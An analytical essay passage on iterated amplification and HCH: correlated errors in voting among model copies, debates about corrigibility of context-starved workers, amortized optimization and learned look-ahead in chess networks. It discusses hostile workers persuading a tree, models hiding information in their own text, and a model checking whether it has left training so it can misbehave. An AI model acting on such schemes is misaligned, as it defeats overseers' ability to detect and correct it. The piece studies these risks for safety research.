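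The reader asked why a worker should have any chance of failing, since this seemed to conflict with the rest of the design. The tree is supposed to start with workers whose inputs are so small that the workers are always corrigible, and amplification is supposed to keep them corrigible.

Keeping inputs small doesn't prevent every failure inside a worker. A person can have a breakdown while answering a harmless question, and a model can learn an imperfect imitation of a reliable person. Many language models also choose each word partly at random, so they will occasionally choose a bad one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports evidence of such random errors from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Models received exact instructions, but their accuracy fell as the number of moves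 grew, in the way one would expect if small random errors were accumulating.

These errors are accidental, though, and Christiano's calculation is about hostile workers. There is less reason to expect a model to turn hostile at a fixed rate on every question. A model's failures probably depend partly on chance and partly on the question. If so, copies given the same question will tend to fail together.

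### Copies that fail together

The figure of 0.03 per cent holds only if the three workers fail independently. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three copies at once, such as a gap in their training, the group's risk is about 0.12 per cent, even if good workers always recognize each other. Adding more copies cannot bring the risk below 0.1 per cent.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper about competition mathematics, estimates how many independent votes a set of N related votes is worth:

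N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth only 2.6. Telling each copy to use a different strategy, such as working backwards, seems an obvious remedy, but the paper reports that it doesn't work. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same formula and points out that with a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten. Voting can still reach the truth if the shared causes never make a wrong answer more likely than the right one. If they sometimes do, the risk has a floor that no number of voters can lower.

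Language models often behave like this. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models predicted how individual people would vote, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters, and running it five times didn't measurably reduce its errors for the worst-served group. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, asked two small models 198 graduate-level science questions, 64 times each. Majority voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34 to 37 per cent for one model and from 27 to 31 per cent for the other. But it made a correct answer less likely on 57 and 66 per cent of the questions, respectively, because when a model's most common answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

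More thinking may make workers' errors more correlated. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when the mode was on. Designers who rely on voting therefore have a reason to be wary of longer turns, even if longer turns make each worker more accurate.

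Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

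*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote was wrong on about 14 per cent of the questions even though some model had the right answer. Christiano's workers might correct some of these errors by discussing their proposals, but only if the majority could recognize that the dissenter was right.

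### A million moves without a mistake

Voting has nevertheless made some very long tasks possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a system called MAKER to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models nearly always failed with more than five or six disks.

MAKER gives each move to a separate worker, a call to the small language model GPT-4.1-mini. The worker receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position. Other calls answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. MAKER also discards responses that are very long or in the wrong format, because Meyerson and colleagues had found that these often came from faulty reasoning.

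If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of choosing correctly with a lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose one vote in a thousand is wrong. A system that used a single vote for each move would have practically no chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes would raise the chance to 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move. MAKER completed the whole puzzle without an error.

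This worked because the model's errors were mostly independent. In an earlier check on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never went wrong on the same move. But during the full puzzle, one move took 18 votes to settle. Meyerson and colleagues printed two wrong responses in which the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. They couldn't explain why this position was so much harder than others and warned that one such step could ruin a long task.

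In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this happens in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. They gave each move to a separate call and used the same three-vote lead, but did not discard suspicious responses. With 11 pieces on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini model solved the puzzle in 76 per cent of runs. With 12 it succeeded in 16 per cent, and with 13, which takes only 195 moves, it never did. The model got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. On those moves, a larger lead makes the wrong move more likely to win, and the next worker cannot tell that an error occurred.

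Pushkin and Abbé raised the success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76 per cent by having workers plan eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed. This gives each worker a larger part of the task, so it gives up some of the isolation that the local-computation argument relies on. They also found that different models struggled with different moves, which suggests that mixing models might help more here than it did with multiple-choice questions.

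Both puzzles are much easier to divide than the water contract. The researchers supplied the strategy, and every step had one right answer that a simple program could check. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let workers decide how to split a task and vote on the split, which is closer to HCH. The system learned nothing between runs, but with enough votes it multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly, though multiplication also has only one right answer.

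Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny tasks could make AI safer, because each worker sees little of the world and independent workers find it harder to collude. Their experiment didn't test this, since it dealt with a model's mistakes and not with workers trying to do harm. A lone hostile worker would have had little influence in MAKER, where voters never read each other's answers and only identical answers were counted together. Workers advising the council would rarely write identical answers, so they would have to read and discuss each other's proposals, which would give a hostile worker a chance to persuade them.

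## What is assumed about the people in the tree

Voting and discussion protect the council only if most of the workers are good, and "good" has so far covered three assumptions: that the workers mean well, that they reason well enough for the job, and that their good intentions still guide their work when they see only a fragment of the task. A kind and honest worker may still be bad at arithmetic, and even a clever one who sees only "What does [a] mean?" has very little opportunity to act on good intentions.

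### Whether they mean well

Yudkowsky doubted most of Christiano's scheme, but he conceded that an exact imitation of a human would be exactly as aligned as that human. He was "pretty much okay" with somebody giving Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman the keys to the universe, because he expected them to hand the keys back later. He also thought a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do nice things.

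The concession applies only to exact imitations, which neither man thought practical, and to two people whose characters Yudkowsky felt able to judge. He was much less confident about recruiting large numbers of people. He called finding even 100 people trustworthy enough to take part "a huge damned ask", and he suspected that the scheme might need millions. Christiano replied that needing a million people wouldn't be a dealbreaker, and that their real disagreement was about what those people would have to do.

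The number of recruits needed depends partly on the length of a turn. A dozen people working fifteen-minute turns could supply the largest set of demonstrations from the 2018 experiments in three months, whereas about 100 people would need a year if each turn lasted a day. Short turns therefore let the designers be choosier about whom they hire, which is an advantage for safety that doesn't depend on how long a deception takes.

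The workers also have to mean well towards the right person. Christiano pointed out that in iterated amplification some people train the system and others use it. He compared the trainer to an engineer at Google and the user to a visitor to the website. A system loyal to its trainer will serve the user only if the trainer wants it to. Since engineers have imperfect motives, he expected the result to be imperfectly corrigible, and he added that people's relationships around other technologies are much the same. His plan was to train the system to be corrigible towards whoever asks the question. For the water contract, that means the people who supply the demonstrations have to care about helping a council they may never meet.

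Wei Dai thought that designers shouldn't assume that humans are safe and then try to prove that larger systems built around them are safe too. People who behave well in ordinary life may behave badly when they gain a lot of power or face a situation unlike any they have known. Power seems less of a worry for a worker who spends fifteen minutes on clause 14 than for whoever controls the finished system. Unfamiliar situations are a more serious worry, because few people have ever spent their working day answering questions about the meaning of [a].

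### Whether they reason well enough

In a later discussion of OpenAI's plans, Dai asked Christiano how he thought about the general unreliability of human reasoning. His main example was Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave an open box containing a thousand dollars. Most professional decision theorists would take both boxes. Dai thinks this is a mistake, and they would say he is wrong. Whichever side is wrong includes many people who have thought about the problem for years.

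A tree of copies of one decision theorist would probably repeat that theorist's answer, and a vote among the copies would confirm it. Dai added that nearly everyone is overconfident, including about morality. He asked Christiano to guess how future historians would explain why HCH was a good model for AI despite all this.

Christiano had partly answered Yudkowsky by saying that people would eventually reach good enough answers, though he did not claim they would get everything right. He also distinguished HCH from OpenAI's approach at the time, which he thought depended less on HCH being good than on whether teams of weak agents could compete with strong ones.

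The local-computation argument can tolerate a lot of bad reasoning, because its conclusion is only that the tree won't *try* to harm the council. A worker who is overconfident about the cost of replacing pipes makes an honest mistake, which doesn't affect that conclusion. But some mistakes do threaten it. Christiano acknowledged in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that a well-meaning person can still train an unaligned AI, for instance by asking questions that set off a harmful search. Someone who is wrong about Newcomb's problem could still learn to avoid such questions, but there is no reason to expect every decent and intelligent recruit to know how.

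People also disagree about which part of human judgement to trust. Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter saw gut feelings as the safeguard instead. If someone's grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, their reflection has gone wrong, and a gut feeling that killing them is wrong provides the check. Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures who seem conscious, and asked whether anyone would trust their gut about when it is acceptable to switch the game off. He later suggested treating reflection and instinct as checks on each other.

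A tree of brief workers keeps the reflection, in the form of written steps, but may lose much of the instinct. A person recoils from the grand theory because they can see what it proposes. If one worker estimates the size of a population and another works out train timetables, neither has anything to recoil from. But some pieces of a plan should seem wrong even to a worker who doesn't know what the plan is for. Christiano's example was a worker who finds that the next step is to make sure that a meddlesome human can't interfere.

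### What selection, training and instructions could add

Employers can select people for honesty and skill by checking how they have behaved in ordinary jobs, but that record is weaker evidence of how they would behave inside the tree. Yudkowsky wanted a worker who is "still being a good person under some odd strains", such as becoming part of an enormous bureaucracy in which nobody knows what the whole is doing.

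Saunders put more weight on preparation, such as the manual Alice's team writes for Bob. The designers could also spend months teaching the workers about AI safety and try to trip them up with difficult questions before letting them start. Saunders thought this preparation should be safe because people would do it under normal conditions.

One of his examples was a worker who wants to make predictions with the universal prior, a mathematical ideal that considers every possible computer program and gives simpler ones more weight. Christiano had argued that some of those programs might contain agents who would manipulate the predictions. An untrained worker wouldn't think of this, because the method sounds harmless, but a worker who has read the argument knows not to use it.

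Dai, who had called such workers "human transistors", asked for an example of useful instructions that nobody could easily turn into a computer program. Saunders suggested telling a worker to consider what a sentence would mean under each sense of a word in it. A program could do that with a dictionary, but if there were no dictionaries, preparing a person would be easier than compiling a dictionary. Dai replied that dictionaries do exist.

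Saunders had a better case when he compared the two more generally. Instructions in plain language are easier to write than a formal program, though harder to verify, and the worker can use judgement about anything they leave open. However, a manual can only pass on what its writers can put into words. Another participant in the discussion described a very awkward man who carried slips of paper with clever replies and read from them during dates. It is easy to tell him to stop using the slips, but much harder to explain what is wrong with them in a way that keeps him from making similar mistakes.

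One researcher hoped that training the human supervisors could remove all their safety problems, since that would make the technical work much easier. Christiano thought it clear that most of these problems would remain, and that designers would have to account for them in how they use people.

### A translator who sees one word at a time

Selection and training may produce workers who mean well and reason well, but they don't give a worker the context that the design deliberately withholds. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Yudkowsky pointed out that, by default, this person can't express their own taste in restaurant orders. Being allowed to write a different symbol now and then wouldn't help, because the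 person doesn't know which symbol means fish.

The workers in the tree do know the language, but Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that they might be nearly as powerless as if they didn't. A good translator can't fully explain how she translates. She learned from whole sentences in context, and her skill is stored in connections in her brain that she can't inspect. She may be able to use it only when given another sentence in context. If she sees one word at a time, she can say what each word means, but she can't use most of her skill as a translator.

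Dai suggested that helpfulness works the same way. People learn to be helpful by handling whole requests from people whose situation they know something about. They need this skill when they break a request into smaller tasks, because they must then decide what the request means, as a translator does. If the work of breaking up requests is itself split among workers, no worker sees the kind of input needed to use the skill.

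He listed what he seemed to do himself when he tried to be helpful:

- He builds up a picture of the user from everything he knows about that person and about people in general.
- He uses the picture to work out what the request means.
- He looks for an action that balances the request as stated against the user's values and, most importantly, keeps the user in control.

Dai couldn't say exactly how he did any of this, so he couldn't write it down for a worker who sees only fragments.

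Christiano had already accepted that small inputs would make the workers lose some abilities, such as translation. Dai asked whether they would also lose the ability to understand what people mean and to know how to leave people in charge. He thought they probably would. Natural language is full of ambiguities that someone with a shallow grasp of it doesn't notice, so the worker would take requests too literally.

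Suppose the council asks how the city could end the water contract early. An adviser who knows the councillors fear being trapped would say that the city can leave with a year's notice but would owe the company 40 million dollars. A literal worker might reply "by giving a year's notice", because nobody asked about the price. That answer is true, and the worker doesn't mean to mislead anyone, but it could lead the council into the trap it fears.

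Dai tested his concern about ambiguity by giving Christiano a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano sketched how workers might divide the sentence and combine the likely meanings of its parts, which produced one reading. He said the workers would have to go much deeper to find the other, perhaps by searching a very large database for similar phrases. This quick sketch covered only one sentence, so it doesn't show that a full tree would fail, but it suggests that replacing what a fluent reader does in a moment might take a lot of work.

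One remedy is to show workers more, such as the whole request and some background on the council, so that they can use ordinary human understanding. But a large input can also contain an attack, which is why Christiano wanted inputs to be small.

### Learning helpfulness from outside

Christiano had proposed that a group that can't translate by itself could learn to use outside information, including human experts, and that training could then compress what it learned into a form the system can use quickly. Dai considered the same approach for helpfulness. The group would study texts and recordings and ask people questions until it understood what it means to help someone and keep them in control, then use that knowledge to divide tasks more sensibly.

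He had two objections. The first was that if the workers contribute only literal-minded labour and the important knowledge comes from outside, it isn't clear why anyone should use a tree of them instead of ordinary machine learning. The second was that the original dilemma applies to the outside experts too. Suppose the workers ask the town clerk what the councillors really want. If they send her a long briefing, something in it may sway her, and they will mistake her distorted view for the council's. If they send her ten words, they will miss most of what she knows.

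Christiano acknowledged that using outside facts involves a trade-off between benefits and risks. He claimed only that his proposal might separate this trade-off from the problem of training the system. That could be useful, because people can supervise a decision about whom to consult more easily than they can correct a habit built in by training, but they would still have to decide how much to show the clerk.

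Dai concluded that he could see no safe way for such a system to learn corrigibility.

### Incompetent or incorrigible

Christiano's main reply was that Dai had described incompetence. A worker who misses an ambiguity fails to help, but isn't working against the user or trying to escape correction. He had three aims: to reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, find out whether this would draw the system towards good outcomes, and make the system competent enough for that to happen. He thought Dai's argument probably mattered most for the third.

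He agreed that a small core of reasoning couldn't reliably detect ambiguities, but hoped that the tree would gain this ability as it grew. He called Dai's argument a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his own best guess about how amplification could work.

Dai and Christiano had also been using "corrigible" differently, and Dai added a note to his post to say so. Dai's reading was understandable because Christiano's description of a corrigible system included helping users clarify their preferences and remain in control, which seems to require a good understanding of people. Christiano explained that he meant helping to the best of the system's abilities, whatever those were.

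Under that definition, a system can be perfectly corrigible but not very useful. Dai argued that an AI that understands its user less well than a typical person does must either refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant, which would make it more dangerous. Christiano didn't think this followed, since understanding the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe. He also wasn't convinced that the finished system would still be worse than a person at understanding people when it reached human level.

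The participant who described the man with the slips of paper feared that a well-meaning but alien assistant would eventually make a catastrophic mistake without realizing it. Christiano considered such mistakes quite rare. He argued that knowing which binding agreements are good takes great sophistication, but noticing that an agreement binds you forever, and that you should check before making it, takes very little. In the case of the water contract, a worker who knows nothing about the council's politics can still see that twenty years is a long time and recommend that the councillors look at the exit terms themselves.

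This seems to cover large, visible decisions better than small ones. The worker who left out the 40 million dollars had no reason to think a question about notice periods was important. Dai also doubted that the tree's abilities would grow evenly. At a given size, it might be very good at finding ways to cut costs but still poor at noticing what people mind.

### Whether any size is both safe and competent

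Saunders tried to separate the two kinds of failure by distinguishing intent from consequences. A system has "intent corrigibility" if it never deliberately aims at a bad outcome, and he thought iterated amplification needed to guarantee this even in the worst case. A system has "consequence corrigibility" if its actions leave the user in control. Nobody with limited knowledge can guarantee that, so he asked only for good performance on average.

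The boundary was hard to draw. Christiano considered the undetected bank hack a case of incompetence. Saunders classed it as a failure of intent, because the AI had formed a rough model of the user's morals and then optimized too hard against it. His example of a failure of consequences was an AI that underestimates the police, working for a user who doesn't mind the hacking but does mind prison. On his reading, some of the mistakes Dai predicted would count against the safety claim.

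This exchange left Saunders unsure whether any amount of information makes workers both safe and competent. Christiano guessed that a worker would be fairly safe from attack with about 27 bits of input and unsafe with about 100. At 5 bits a word, a hundred-word briefing on what the council wants and fears would take about 500 bits. If a worker needs at least that much to be properly helpful, no input size would make a single worker both safe and helpful.

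Christiano replies, in effect, that a single worker has to be safe but not competent, because the tree can supply the competence. Dai raised the question of whether it can, since a thousand workers who have each seen one word of a sentence may never together understand the sentence.

Saunders saw one reason for hope in the fact that causing serious harm on purpose takes a good deal of general ability. He thought it somewhat likely that a system would understand what it knows about corrigibility before it reached that level of ability. He made an exception for narrow skills that are dangerous by themselves, which the designers would have to avoid training too early.

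A participant proposed an experiment that could test part of this. A malicious expert would recommend deceptive actions in a simulated world, and a tree of workers without context would try to catch every one. The reply was that nobody planned to run it, though it would be interesting. A useful version would give the same recommendations to workers who see one word, one sentence or one page, and count both the deceptions they miss and the honest requests they misread.

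Dai's position doesn't seem to have changed much since. In November 2025, he published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems in AI risk that he had tried to make clearer to other people. It still includes corrigibility and iterated amplification, along with the corrupting effects of power and the manipulation of humans by AI, but doesn't revisit the 2018 argument. When a reader asked in the comments whether anyone had made progress, he wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems with iterated amplification and had attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work".

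## Learned workers that do a great deal in one fast step

A trained model that replaces a human worker may need less than a second per question, so a fifteen-minute limit hardly restricts it. What it can do in a second depends on what it has already learned, which the limit doesn't affect.

### Searching now or having searched before

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) distinguishes two ways of finding a good answer. Direct optimization begins when the question arrives. For example, a chess program searches through possible sequences of moves and replies, and can search further with more time. Amortized optimization does the heavy computation beforehand. A developer collects many problems with good solutions and trains a network to produce the solution from the problem. The network then answers a new problem by generalizing from the old ones. The method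 is called amortized because it spreads a large initial computation over many answers that each take little computation.

In symbols, let V(x, a) measure how good answer a is for question x. A direct optimizer computes

a* = argmax V(x, a), taken over all possible answers a,

afresh for every question. An amortized optimizer has a function f(x; φ) with adjustable numbers φ. Training finds the φ for which f comes closest, on average, to the known solutions in a large set of examples. To answer a question, the system then computes f(x; φ) once, without using V at all.

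Suppose somebody wants the council to sign the water contract. He could write forty openings for a summary and keep the most persuasive, but a fifteen-minute limit would reduce how many he could try. A network that has learned from 100,000 summaries and their readers' ratings can write a persuasive opening immediately, because the trial and error happened during training, before any worker's clock started. So the argument's premise about time covers only direct optimization.

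Distillation deliberately stores a tree's work in this way. If a model matched the eleven-worker tree perfectly, each of its answers would contain up to two and three-quarter hours of work. A model that matched a tree of eleven such models would put about 30 hours into an answer, and another round would raise that to about 333 hours, or two weeks of nonstop work. The model might still answer in a second. Because it would no longer be doing only fifteen minutes' worth of thinking, its safety would have to come from the tree it imitated and from how well it had learned.

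Millidge thought that amortized systems were probably safer than direct ones. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can do something completely unlike its earlier behaviour. An amortized system tends to stay near its training data, so developers can influence it by choosing the data, and he expected fewer sudden jumps in ability. He saw the main risk as a network generalizing wrongly and producing dangerous behaviour that the data didn't support. Staying near the training data is an advantage if the data are good, but in iterated amplification each round's data come from a more capable tree than the previous round's.

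Many systems, such as AlphaGo, combine direct and amortized optimization, so *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on Millidge's post, treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

### Intuition in people and networks

People also rely on stored answers. According to Millidge, research in cognitive science suggests that people respond almost entirely from habit when a task is familiar or when they are distracted or overloaded. They can plan when a task is new and they have the energy to concentrate. A short turn probably pushes a human worker towards habit. Someone who reads clause 14 and immediately feels that something is missing draws on years of experience with contracts, or with people who leave things out.

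A brief human and a fast network both work quickly, so the important differences between them are where their intuitions came from and what the learning process rewarded. A person acquires intuitions over decades of living with other people, who usually object to being lied to. The designers have had similar experiences, so they can guess fairly well how a recruit will react, and they can check how she has behaved before. But some people have learned worse habits. An experienced swindler can size up a stranger in seconds, so a fifteen-minute turn is more than enough time for him, and designers have to keep him out by choosing their recruits carefully.

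A network's intuitions come from its training data and what the training rewarded. If training rewarded matching honest workers' answers, the network may have picked up something like their habits. If it rewarded the councillors' approval, the network has learned what they approve of, which may include flattery as well as accuracy. Both networks could read the same clause and answer in the same fraction of a second. The designers would have to know how each was trained or examine how it works to tell them apart.

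### Chess without search

Chess shows how much a network can store, because the strongest programs have traditionally relied on search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess. They gave Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess program, a twentieth of a second per move to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

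The Google DeepMind researchers then trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. A person who played ten games a day would need about 2,700 years to get through the games used to make its training data. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays the move with the best predicted result. It doesn't look ahead by playing out sequences of moves.

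On Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, against human players. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level. They also compared it with other programs, both in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles that required a full sequence of correct moves:

| Player | Searches when choosing a move? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
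| DeepMind network, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| DeepMind network, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-suggesting network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, a twentieth of a second per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network can't simply have memorized them. It nearly matched AlphaZero with search on the puzzles, but was clearly weaker than the program whose evaluations it was trained to predict.

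The rating of 2895 calls for some caution, because the network reached only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans often resign lost positions that a program would play on, that the two groups of players are hard to compare, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had some help from Stockfish, which chose among the network's five best moves when both judged all five almost certain to win.

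It needed this help because it couldn't remember its plans. In a winning position, it might start one winning line and switch to another on the next move, and sometimes it failed to win. This weakness is mildly encouraging for the local-computation argument. A learned worker might likewise be very good at giving a single misleading answer but unable to keep up a deception over several turns, unless every copy had learned the same bias.

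Search still produces the strongest chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, which also searches. These ratings come from a different list and aren't comparable with Lichess ratings. The paper also reports that no language model was then known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. A network can therefore have a very strong stored skill in one area that a much more general model lacks. Designers who want to know what a worker can do in a second have to test the skills that worry them.

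### Looking ahead inside a single step

A network might do some searching of its own while it computes an answer, even without an outside search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the network that suggests moves for Leela, which has 109 million parameters and processes each position in 15 layers, or stages of calculation. They turned off the outside search and chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one didn't.

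Jenner and colleagues then ran the network on a puzzle and replaced its internal values for one square with values from a slightly different position. Changing the square where the player's second move would land had a much larger effect than changing most other squares. In the tenth layer, it reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. A simple statistical tool could also identify the player's best second move from the network's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they chose puzzles in which looking ahead would be useful.

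Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signal there was weak. The network also processed alternative lines of play, and when Cruz interfered with the squares used by one good line, it often switched to another. The amount of look-ahead depended heavily on the type of position.

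Millidge had expected powerful search inside a network to be difficult, because a network has a fixed number of layers and can't easily branch or repeat a calculation. He was quite uncertain and thought larger or different networks might change this. Leela's look-ahead is far more limited than a full tree search, so he may be right about powerful search. But a network that answers in one step can still do some planning in that step.

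Designers might respond by limiting the number of layers as well as the time. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers, and so the number of consecutive steps, while keeping the total number of parameters the same. A network with 16 layers solved 81.3 per cent of a set of puzzles, one with eight solved 79.5 per cent, and one with four solved 40.5 per cent. If language tasks behave similarly, a mild limit on depth would do little for safety, and a strict one would make the worker much less useful.

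A network may also work something out and not use it in its answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move appeared in the middle layers but the network ended up choosing another. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead had worked normally, but later layers favoured safer play, often over a winning sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the network's internal values away from safety, it found the correct move in 71.7 per cent of the cases.

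This gives some hope that training can produce caution strong enough to override what an internal search finds. However, somebody who saw only the quiet final move wouldn't know that the network had also found the attack. Similarly, a harmless answer from a learned worker is weak evidence that the worker couldn't have produced a harmful one.

### Measuring what a model can do without writing

Language models can also combine facts before they write anything. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemma-2-27B received pairs of items linked by a third item that was never mentioned. For example, a pair might be a university and the capital of its country, with the country left out. After 20 examples, the model completed new pairs with high accuracy, and its internal values suggested that it had first worked out the missing link.

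*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes a less orderly process. Models sometimes directly recalled the fact needed for a later step, in a way the paper calls "intuition-like". They could also know every separate fact and fail to combine them. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether a model went through the steps or jumped to the end. These tests involve only short chains of facts, so they provide little evidence about how long a deception a model could plan silently.

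A more useful measure for the tree would be how long a task, in human time, a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can estimate this "silent horizon" by timing people on tasks of different lengths, making the model answer the same tasks immediately, and finding the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a silent horizon of ten minutes could probably inflate a cost estimate without writing out any reasoning. It would probably have to write out some reasoning to invent a convincing breakdown of the false figure, and somebody might notice.

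Such a horizon wouldn't be a firm safety limit. A model that succeeds half the time on ten-minute tasks will also succeed on some longer ones, and a large tree gives it many chances to do so. Results on one skill may not apply to another. The DeepMind network would do extremely well on chess but couldn't read a contract, and a model's horizon on arithmetic may be a poor predictor of its ability to guess what a council wants to hear. Each new model would also need a new measurement.

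Forbidding written reasoning doesn't restrict a language model to one step, because it writes its answer in small pieces and each piece becomes part of its input for the next. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a later version of Millidge's post, points out that a model could carry out an optimization across several steps by hiding information in its own text. Millidge thought this would probably be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction, but noted that the purpose of a scratchpad is to carry information from one step to the next. A scratchpad lets a worker do more, but it also moves some of the work out of the network and into text that others can read.

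### A program that does one thing too many

If time limits don't control a worker's stored skills, training has to control them. Yudkowsky called one difficulty with this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily test whether the program solves the cube and reward it for using fewer moves, but testing whether it does only that is much harder. Yudkowsky imagined a program that solves the cube perfectly and also uses the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals.

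A worker who summarizes the yearly fees in the water contract raises the same problem. Others can check the total, but they can't easily check whether the worker chose the wording to encourage the council to sign. Christiano described the cause slightly differently. He said that training optimizes a model only for X, but the resulting model may itself optimize for something else, Y, and its actions will then serve both.

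An exact imitation of a human would avoid the problem because it would add nothing of its own, and this possibility was what most interested Yudkowsky about Christiano's approach. But he thought exact imitation would require a more powerful learner than doing the task well would. Building a program that plays Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that no scholar can tell the difference is harder than building one that beats him. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

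A system that could imitate a person perfectly might therefore be more intelligent than any human, and its developers would need to know that it was safe before they could use it to make safe workers. A weaker system would imitate people imperfectly, and its safety would depend on how its imitation fell short. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points duller, but not with an imitation that merely convinced people it was human, because it might have any number of harmful properties that they couldn't detect.

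Christiano's plan allowed the imitations to make errors as long as they avoided problematic optimization, and informed oversight was supposed to check that they did. He suggested training each model together with a second one that explains its reasoning, and letting the two share internal parameters so that the explanations could draw on what the first model was computing.

Christiano suggested three ways to make the models reliable. Another system could search for inputs that make a model behave badly, and researchers might prove that the model behaves acceptably over a whole range of inputs or look inside it for dangerous reasoning. In another discussion, a participant worried about a model that uses 99 per cent of its effort to behave well and 1 per cent to work out whether it has left training and can safely misbehave. Christiano agreed that this was the threat his methods had to address.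 He thought the overseers might have an advantage because they could examine the inside of the model and would only need to find signs of suspicious thinking, which might appear long before any harmful action.

The chess research partly supports this, since Sandmann and colleagues found moves that the network had worked out and then rejected. But the researchers knew the correct move in every puzzle and what look-ahead should look like. Overseers of the worker on clause 14 might not know what a harmful plan looked like, or where in a much larger model to search for one.

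The checking could require a great deal of human work. One approach Christiano had once listed was to train about a million different predictors, hoping that at least one would be faithful, and to consult a real person where they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated that a scheme like this might need 14 million samples, each taking a person a day. Christiano thought clever mathematics could reduce the number enormously, but by then he had become pessimistic about the approach for other reasons. He also considered even a tenfold slowdown almost fatal, because it would give developers a strong reason to use something faster and less safe.

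### The case that imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about models that learn by imitating people. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they did. A model that did these things would be a terrible imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one. They therefore think anyone who expects a highly advanced imitator to cause human extinction needs a very careful argument.

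Cohen and Hutter reply to six such arguments, most of which involve some part of the model pursuing its own goals. Yudkowsky had argued that a model that can simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to make plans. They answer that a model can contain this ability without using it to control the world. For example, part of the model might work out which emails a person would send to get a computer factory built, but not send them. The planning part also needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and there is no reason a model that imitates a human planner would supply the ones needed for taking over the world.

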